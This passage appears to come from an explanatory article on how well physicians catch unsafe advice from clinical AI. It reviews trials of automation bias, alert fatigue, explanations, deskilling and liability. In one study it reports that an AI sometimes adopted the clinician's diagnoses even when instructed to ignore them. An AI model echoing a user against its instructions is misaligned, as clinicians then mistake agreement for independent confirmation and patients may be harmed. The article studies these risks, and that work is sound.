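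Physicians who received flawed advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice on all six. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average probably understates the effect of a flawed recommendation, because it includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the others by about 28 points. The effect may have been larger still among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

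Physicians did much worse in an experiment on neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain and nervous system disorders. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians with expertise in this field from 42 countries. Each made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with a conversational AI. The AI gave sound advice in one condition and deliberately harmful advice in the other, and the physicians did not know about the two conditions.

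The researchers analysed 2,485 decisions for which experts had agreed on a correct option and a harmful one. Physicians chose the harmful option 49% of the time when the advice was harmful, compared with 2% when it was sound. The share of correct choices fell from 83% with sound advice to 25% with harmful advice. In about a quarter of decisions made with harmful advice, physicians chose neither option. Experience did not clearly protect physicians against harmful advice. Of the 190 physicians who chose a harmful option at least once after harmful advice, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI.

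This was close to a worst case because the researchers chose in advance which decisions would get harmful advice, whereas ordinary software errors are more haphazard. The London experiment was unusually favourable to physicians, so the catch rate in practice may well lie between the rates in these two studies. A more exact estimate is difficult because the studies measured different things: refusals of a dose in London, the quality of reasoning in Pakistan and harmful choices in neurocritical care.

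Much of the gap probably comes from how easy the errors were to see. In London, each physician could compare the recommended dose with their own, and the two were often far apart. A subtly wrong diagnosis with a plausible argument is harder to catch.

A run of good advice can also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The London experiment also began with safe advice, but only for one patient.

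Clinicians may notice that something is wrong with a recommendation and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study cited by the same article relied little on AI when classifying images. Specialists may rely more on their own judgement in a familiar task, although the neurocritical-care physicians were also working in their own field.

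Doctors may not learn from the results of bad advice either. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly labelled fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, doctors didn't notice that patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The researchers think the effect may be weaker in specialist fields where doctors constantly adjust treatment, which would include intensive care.

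Most of these experiments test whether physicians reject wrong advice, but the most serious LLM errors are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) found that in a benchmark of 100 specialist consultations, more than 80% of severe errors came from leaving out something the patient needed. Physicians can compare a recommended dose with the one they would have chosen, but they notice a missing test only if they already know the patient needs it. The 83% from London is therefore weak evidence of how often physicians would catch severe omissions.

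### How many unsafe recommendations get through?

A stop rate measures how well physicians catch unsafe advice, but the number of patients at risk also depends on how often the advice is unsafe. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% of them are unsafe. The 5% is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate.

Then 500 recommendations would be unsafe and 9,500 would be safe. If physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, as in London, they would catch 415 and let 85 through. If they also stopped 29% of the safe ones, they would stop 2,755 safe recommendations. If they stopped 50% of the unsafe ones, roughly the rate the neurocritical-care experiment suggests, 250 would get through.

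Under the London rates, only 415 of the 3,170 stopped recommendations, or 13%, would be unsafe. In the experiment, the share was about 59%, because a third of the advice was unsafe. Physicians whose objections are usually unnecessary might start to object less often. In daily use, they may therefore stop fewer than 29% of safe recommendations, and the share of unsafe recommendations they stop could also fall below 83%.

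Better software could be safer even if it made physicians less careful, as long as its errors became rare enough and no more severe. If 1% of the 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians caught none of them, 100 would reach patients, slightly more than the 85 that would get through at a 5% error rate with the London check.

### The harm physicians do without the tool

Physicians also make harmful decisions without software, so the 85 unsafe recommendations are not all extra harm. To compare harm with and without the software, suppose that physicians either follow its advice exactly or reject it and use their own plan. Suppose also that their own plans are harmful in 3% of cases, whether or not the software's advice is safe.

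Without the software, 300 of the 10,000 patients would receive harmful treatment. With it, 85 would receive harmful treatment that the software recommended, and another 95 would receive it under the physician's own plan (3% of the 3,170 cases in which the physician rejected the advice). The software would therefore reduce the total from 300 to 180. But if only 1% of physicians' own plans were harmful, the total would rise from 100 without the software to about 117 with it.

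The table shows how harmful physicians' own plans would have to be for the software to neither increase nor reduce harm overall. The 75% and 91% rates are the ends of the London confidence interval.

| Unsafe advice that physicians stop | Unsafe recommendations that get through | Break-even rate of harmful plans without the software |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 45 | 0.7% |
| 83% | 85 | 1.2% |
| 75% | 125 | 1.8% |
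| 50% | 250 | 3.6% |

Harmful plans may be common in some clinics. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 to the Kenyan clinics that later ran the AI Consult trial. The physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the notes that clinical officers had written before seeing the AI's advice. In 9% of visits, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. In the same study, as mentioned earlier, the AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits.

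That harmful advice reached the final notes of 67 visits. In 118 visits, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk already in the officer's notes. By this count the tool did more good than harm, but the count is based only on the notes and doesn't account for how serious each problem was.

Wu and colleagues also compare the potential harm from AI with that from doing nothing. On their benchmark, individual AI systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Doing nothing is a low standard, though, since few physicians would choose it for a patient they had referred to a specialist for advice.

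### When physicians and AI make the same mistakes

The break-even rates assume that physicians' own plans are equally likely to be harmful whether the software's advice is safe or unsafe. If physicians and the software tend to err on the same patients, physicians' review is least reliable for the patients who receive unsafe advice. In the extreme case, physicians would make harmful plans only for patients who also received unsafe advice. Safe advice would then prevent no harm, because the physicians' own plans for the other patients would already be safe.

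In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis on the records of 6,928 patients. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its policy had a higher value than the clinicians' overall. But the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Physicians might most want help with these same patients.

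The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment option in advance. Without AI, physicians chose a top-rated option only 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice in only 31.8% of decisions.

Even so, physicians who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time. The improvement over working without AI was not statistically significant, but they clearly did better than if they had always followed the advice. Many of them followed the advice only in part. When it was poor, they tended to choose a nearby treatment, such as by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressor. These nearby plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the advice. A few physicians said the AI had made them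 think harder about the patient.

Physicians' judgement of the advice was imperfect. The share of physicians choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% without the advice to 26.8% with it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The AI also influenced physicians in ways that counting accepted and rejected recommendations would not show.

When a physician and an AI make the same mistake, researchers can tell whether the AI caused it only if they know what the physician would have done without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them.

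When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. Taken at face value, this means that for every 100 wrong suggestions, physicians would have made the same mistake about 39 times anyway, and seeing the suggestions led to about 17 more mistakes. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true difference could be zero or much larger.

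Part of the overlap may have arisen because the assistant had only the information that came up in the consultation, so it might have lacked any symptom the physician didn't ask about. Physicians can also pass on their errors more directly. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* that clinicians' input can lead an AI model to a harmful decision as well as an accurate one. A physician who tells the AI what they suspect may then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

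Despite these shared mistakes, physicians in the Spanish study performed better overall with the assistant. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI visible and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, physicians without the AI had no reference materials, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant.

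### When rejecting the advice is the mistake

When the AI is right more often than the physician, overriding it can lead to deaths. In the earlier example, where 3% of physicians' own plans were harmful, 180 patients were harmed despite the software. Of these, 85 were harmed because a physician accepted unsafe advice, and 83 because a physician rejected safe advice and followed their own harmful plan. If more than about 3.1% of physicians' own plans were harmful, rejecting safe advice would do more harm than accepting unsafe advice.

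In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone averaged about 90%. Access to GPT-4 didn't bring the physicians up to its level, though the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.

Later studies found larger benefits for physicians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a trial with 70 clinicians to test ways of building AI into the diagnostic process. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better than with conventional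 resources whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but still didn't outperform the AI alone.

Wu and colleagues asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases from their benchmark, with or without help from GPT-5.4. AI assistance improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 had often suggested something appropriate that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's responses in the chats.

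That result also suggests that the physicians contributed something GPT-5.4 had missed. But the scoring may favour long, complete plans over short ones, because the grader often counted anything not explicitly stated as an omission. Physicians may leave out suggestions they consider obvious or impractical.

Other studies suggest that physicians can use good advice well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% after reading AI advice. They added few inappropriate items, and one rejected a suggestion to start thyroid medication before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The result is encouraging, but nine physicians are too few to establish a reliable rate.

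*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) reports a larger study with 81 orthopaedic physicians. The AI alone outperformed physicians working without it, and physicians at all three experience levels did better with its help. Average diagnostic accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 60.9% across the levels without AI, and from 72.7% to 76.0% with it. The gap between levels may have narrowed because the less experienced physicians gained most. Many physicians may also have simply adopted the AI's answers, in which case they would not reliably catch the wrong ones.

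These results don't mean that hospitals should remove the physician. Most of the comparisons used written cases that already included the relevant facts, whereas at the bedside someone first has to notice them. Physicians can also be much better than the software at some tasks. In the complex sepsis cases studied by Sivaraman and colleagues, always following the AI would have been considerably worse than letting physicians decide.

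Researchers can tell whether overrides help in practice only if they know who was right when physicians and the AI disagreed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) follows nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some radiologists rejected about half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them, so whether a false alarm was caught could depend on who read the scan.

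Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not found. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found an embolism. Some of the original overrides may therefore have been wrong, and those patients may have received blood thinners they didn't need. But treatment can dissolve a clot within 30 days, so a clear follow-up scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong.

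## What makes the physician's check stronger or weaker?

How well physicians catch wrong advice depends partly on conditions a hospital can control, such as what the screen shows beside a recommendation, when physicians see it, and how many false alarms the software produces.

### Explanations

Many developers add an explanation to the software's output, hoping that physicians will notice when the reason for a recommendation is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

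The clinicians reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Another six cases included AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

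| Source of the prediction | Change in accuracy without a heat map | Change with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is compatible with both no recovery and recovery of more than half the loss.

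The heat maps exposed the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map that highlighted areas outside the lungs, where features such as bone density indicate age. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed the patient with pneumonia. To catch the error, they had to work out from the highlighted spine that the model was responding to age, and then decide that age was a poor reason for the diagnosis. The second step is not obvious, because pneumonia is more common in old people.

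Explanations also made little difference to how much an AI's advice changed the sepsis doses that intensive-care doctors chose. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues showed 86 doctors 16 patient cases each. For each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a simple display of the patient measurements that had influenced them most. The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without it. Several doctors commented that the measurements in the explanation didn't seem physiologically plausible. The study used the AI Clinician's own doses without planting errors, so it didn't test whether explanations would help a doctor reject a dangerous dose.

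The same team later examined dangerous doses in the London sepsis simulation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 physicians looked (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). The AI screen showed the recommendation and four explanations at once, including the patient features that most influenced the recommendation and examples from the training data.

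Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The researchers attribute almost all of this difference to the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether that gap was real. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have read the AI screen less closely. Although they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, physicians in this experiment probably recognised a dangerous dose from the dose itself.

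An explanation can be accurate and still not reveal an error. Suppose software recommends far too much fluid for a patient with low blood pressure. A list of its most influential inputs will have blood pressure at the top, which looks sensible but doesn't show that the amount is wrong. A heat map centred on the lung shows where the model found something, but not whether it mistook fluid for infection. An explanation of the recommended treatment won't normally mention a test that the software overlooked.

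Simply having an explanation may also reassure people. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-clinical experiment in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor.

The best evidence that explanations help physicians comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis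 with little or no explanation.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 80.0% with the list. The reasoning therefore seems to have added nothing to radiologists' ability to reject a wrong diagnosis. (The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats.)

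Part of the overall gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The poor result for the list is perhaps the more useful finding, because listing alternatives seems like a way to keep physicians open-minded. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options may look complete and discourage physicians from considering others.

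Other favourable results provide little evidence about how physicians handle wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In a study reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations to predictions was not statistically significant.

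### Deciding before seeing the advice

Physicians in the London simulation always chose a dose before seeing the advice. This probably helped them reject extreme doses, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians. In one group, a customised version of GPT-4 analysed the case before the clinician answered. In the other, clinicians wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They could revise their answers after reading its response. The system also summarised where its answers and the clinician's agreed and disagreed.

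Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first. When the clinicians went first, they scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after the AI's input. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (1.1 to 16).

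That result is weak evidence against deciding first, because the researchers planted no errors in the advice. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average clinician, so clinicians would usually have improved their scores by deferring to it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about cases where deferring is a mistake, which are the cases where a safety check matters.

Asking clinicians to decide first has the advantage of recording what they would have done without the AI. After clinicians in the group that answered first saw the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A hospital that shows the advice first can't observe either kind of change.

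The order can also affect the AI's answer. The researchers examined 58 cases and found that the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them and in 3% of those where it went first. The AI sometimes followed the clinician even when instructed to ignore the clinician's view. When the AI has seen the clinician's view, its agreement is weak evidence that the clinician was right.

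A hospital could avoid both problems by running the software on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has recorded a decision. This takes some extra time, which an urgent case may not allow. The ynet headline *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* describes a similar new instruction to doctors to interpret first and turn to AI afterwards.

### Showing how far to trust each answer

Physicians can't check every recommendation equally carefully, so it would help to know which ones most need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to identify these. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could choose whether to consult. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.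 The physicians had all been trained to use LLMs. The trial required at least 10 hours of this training, according to its registry entry as reproduced in FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

Half of the physicians received two extra cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic starting expectation. The other was a rating of the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different model families.

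Physicians shown the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those not shown them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons, so these two figures can't be used to calculate how much of the loss the cues recovered. The 7.6-point difference may reflect better use of sound advice as well as better rejection of flawed advice. Physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

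The larger uncertainty is how well the rating would work on errors that an LLM makes by itself. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. In ordinary use, an LLM may be wrong because the case is misleading or because its training texts contain a mistake that other LLMs' training texts also contain. Other LLMs would then be more likely to approve the answer. A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, since it directs the physician's attention elsewhere.

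More information doesn't always improve decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw AI predictions.

### Too many false alarms

An alert about a rare event is usually false, even when the model is fairly good. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who will develop a condition and 10% of those who won't. The table shows the alerts it would produce among 1,000 patients.

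| Patients who develop the condition | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5 (0.5%) | 4 | About 100 | 4% |

The model is equally good in every row. The false alerts outnumber the true ones in the lower rows because there are so many more healthy patients to flag by mistake. If p is the share of patients who develop the condition, s the share of those whom the model flags, and f the share of the others whom it flags, then the share of alerts that are true is:

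sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Catching more of the sick patients barely raises the share of alerts that are true. If the model in the second row caught all 20, only 17% of its alerts would be true. To make half of them true while still catching 16, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%. In hospitals, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model had sepsis, which is close to the second row.

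A nurse who dismissed every alert in the second row without reading it would be right 86% of the time but would ignore 16 patients who needed help. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in prescribing software. Many of those overrides were probably correct, so a high rate doesn't prove that clinicians were careless. The risk is that they get used to dismissing alerts and then dismiss a true one.

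In 2017, Ancker and colleagues examined how clinicians in outpatient practices responded to reminders and drug alerts. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and fell further when reminders about the same patient were repeated. They found no evidence that a heavy workload by itself had this effect, or that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over time. This was an observational study of simple alerts, but it suggests that hospitals should begin by removing repeated alerts. The New Jersey hospitals did something similar by withholding deterioration alerts for patients who had recently triggered one.

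Clinicians who are tired of alerts may also stop using a system altogether. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare, lists alert fatigue among the reasons hospitals struggle to get staff to adopt promising AI tools.

An alert's content matters as well as its frequency. RheumNow's *Can EMR treatment suggestions improve decision making* describes a trial in which physicians considered two invented cases, about referral for hip surgery and opioids for back pain. They could keep the current plan or switch to an alternative that the record system suggested. Among physicians who saw one alternative, 44% switched, compared with 62% of those who saw two or more. All the alternatives were appropriate, so the trial shows how to get good advice accepted. A longer list might also make bad advice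 more persuasive, as the five-item list did for the radiologists.

### Losing the skill to disagree

After months or years of working with AI, a physician who rarely chooses a dose unaided may no longer have a firm opinion to compare with the software's.

The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

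Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One possible explanation is that doctors who had become used to the AI's markers searched less carefully without them.

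This was a before-and-after comparison, so the software may not have caused the fall in detection. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in that period, 1,382 including those with AI, and busier doctors may have hurried. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is still below the original rate without it. The software should, if anything, raise detection, so this suggests that something else had changed too. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change of habit seems more likely, and it might be easier to reverse.

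It is unclear how far the result applies to treatment advice, where the physician reads a recommendation instead of searching an image. Most experiments on medical AI last about an hour, which is too short to detect changes that develop over time. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered a single point in time and call for longer studies.

### Why better software can weaken the check

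Even physicians who keep their skills may check less as the software improves, because they find fewer unsafe recommendations. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. If 5% of recommendations are unsafe, a physician finds one every 40 minutes of checking, on average. If 0.1% are unsafe, it takes about 33 hours. A busy physician could reasonably decide to spend that time on something else.

If the software made fewer errors, physicians' objections would also be justified even less often. At the London stop rates, cutting the software's error rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers the share of stopped recommendations that are unsafe from 13% to about 0.3%, which gives physicians another reason to object less.

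People also tend to miss rare things, even when they are looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overestimate how often physicians catch errors in software that rarely fails. The errors that remain in good software may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

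A weaker check doesn't necessarily lead to more harm if the software's errors stay rare. It becomes dangerous if the software gets worse again, perhaps after an update or a change in the hospital's patients. Suppose the share of unsafe recommendations returns to 5%, but physicians have become used to reliable advice and stop only 20% of the unsafe ones. In every 10,000 recommendations, 400 unsafe ones would get through, compared with 85 at the London stop rate.

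### Which measures have the best evidence?

Confidence signals have the most direct support, because physicians in a randomized trial did better with them when half of the advice was wrong. But this was one small trial with written cases and planted errors. Before relying on such a signal, a hospital should find out how often it shows high confidence for the software's own mistakes.

Reducing false and repeated alerts comes next. No trial is needed to show that most alerts about rare events will be false, and observational evidence links repeated alerts to lower acceptance. It is less certain how many patients would benefit from fewer alerts.

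The case for having physicians decide before they see the advice is mostly theoretical. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the opposite order did slightly better, but the advice was too good for the trial to test how well physicians catch errors. Recording the physician's first decision is still worthwhile where time allows, because it shows whether the advice makes decisions better or worse.

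Explanations of the AI's advice have been tested more than the other measures, and the results are mostly disappointing when the advice is wrong. Explanations may help physicians use good advice, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them to protect against bad advice. Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution against losing skill, but it has the weakest evidence. The colonoscopy study shows at most that physicians may lose skill, and it doesn't show that practice would prevent this.

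## Who answers for harm when the physician decides?

Hospitals usually leave the physician responsible for any decision that clinical AI supports. That responsibility can mean moral accountability, which concerns whether it is fair to blame someone for harm, or legal liability, which concerns whether a court can make them pay for it. As Habli and colleagues point out, either can exist without the other. For example, a hospital may have to compensate a patient for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a developer may deserve blame for hiding a fault that no patient could prove in court.

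### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they meet two conditions, both of which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that they had control over the action or lost it through recklessness. The epistemic (knowledge) condition requires that they understood well enough what they were doing and what would probably follow, or that their ignorance was negligent. A doctor who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial has control but lacks knowledge, so we would normally excuse the mistake.

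Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to the AI Clinician. A physician who orders the recommended dose meets both conditions for the final choice, but doesn't control how the software turns the patient's data into a dose and usually can't see how it does. The software may also process the data differently than a doctor would. It doesn't use the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice. A doctor might disregard a bizarre blood result as a sampling error, while the software treats it as accurate. The developers, in turn, can't foresee everything that happens on a ward. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets both conditions, and that assessments of blame should include developers and safety engineers.

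This argument may set the knowledge condition too high. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and they use automated readings of heart tracings without seeing how the machine produced them. They do need to know how often the drug or the reading fails, and in which patients. Doctors often lack that information about AI. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a diabetes recommender is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Whether the doctor is to blame for following it then depends largely on what the developer and the hospital disclosed.

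A physician's control over a decision can also be merely formal. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, has its physicians review the output and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The physicians can reject any recommendation but have no time to examine it. Much of the blame for a missed error would then belong to whoever set the workload.

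### A middle course between checking everything and trusting the tool

An AI adviser adds little if physicians work out every case themselves, but its advice goes unchecked if they don't. This dilemma, described at the start, affects accountability as well as safety. Physicians who accept advice blindly have even less control and knowledge than before.

The first half of the dilemma is overstated, because a physician who works out every case can still benefit from a second opinion that catches a mistake. The tool may therefore prevent harm even though it saves no time.

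As a middle course, physicians could decide first and look again only when the software disagrees. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 3% of physicians' own plans and 5% of the software's recommendations are harmful. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong and at no other time. In 10,000 cases, they would disagree 770 times, with the software right in 285 and the physician right in 485. In another 15 cases, both would be wrong, but the physician would not look again because the software would agree.

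Lawton and colleagues object that this avoids the problem only when the physician and the software agree. When they disagree, the physician still has to choose between trusting the software and overruling it. That is true, but the choice now arises in fewer than 8% of cases, so the hospital might be able to arrange a colleague's opinion or another test for each.

The larger difficulty is that many treatment decisions have no single right answer. In the complex sepsis cases studied by Sivaraman and colleagues, only 8.0% of physicians working without AI chose exactly what the AI would have recommended. A rule requiring a second look at every disagreement would have flagged almost all of their decisions. For doses, a hospital would have to decide how large a difference matters, and sepsis treatment has no gold standard to base that on. The rule suits yes-or-no questions better, such as whether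 a scan shows a bleed. Even then, the physician has to form an opinion on every case, and the rule misses mistakes that both the physician and the software make.

### What malpractice law rewards

In the United States, a physician is generally liable for malpractice if they injure a patient by failing to meet the standard of care, which is roughly the care a competent physician in the same specialty would provide. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to eight cases in which a physician receives advice from an AI. The cases assume that the physician chooses between a standard treatment and a non-standard one, and that only one is right for the patient.

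| AI recommends | Advice is | Physician | Patient receives | Result | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | Standard care | Good | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Non-standard care | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Standard care | Injury | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Non-standard care | Good | No |
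| Non-standard care | Right | Follows it | Non-standard care | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects it | Standard care | Injury | No |
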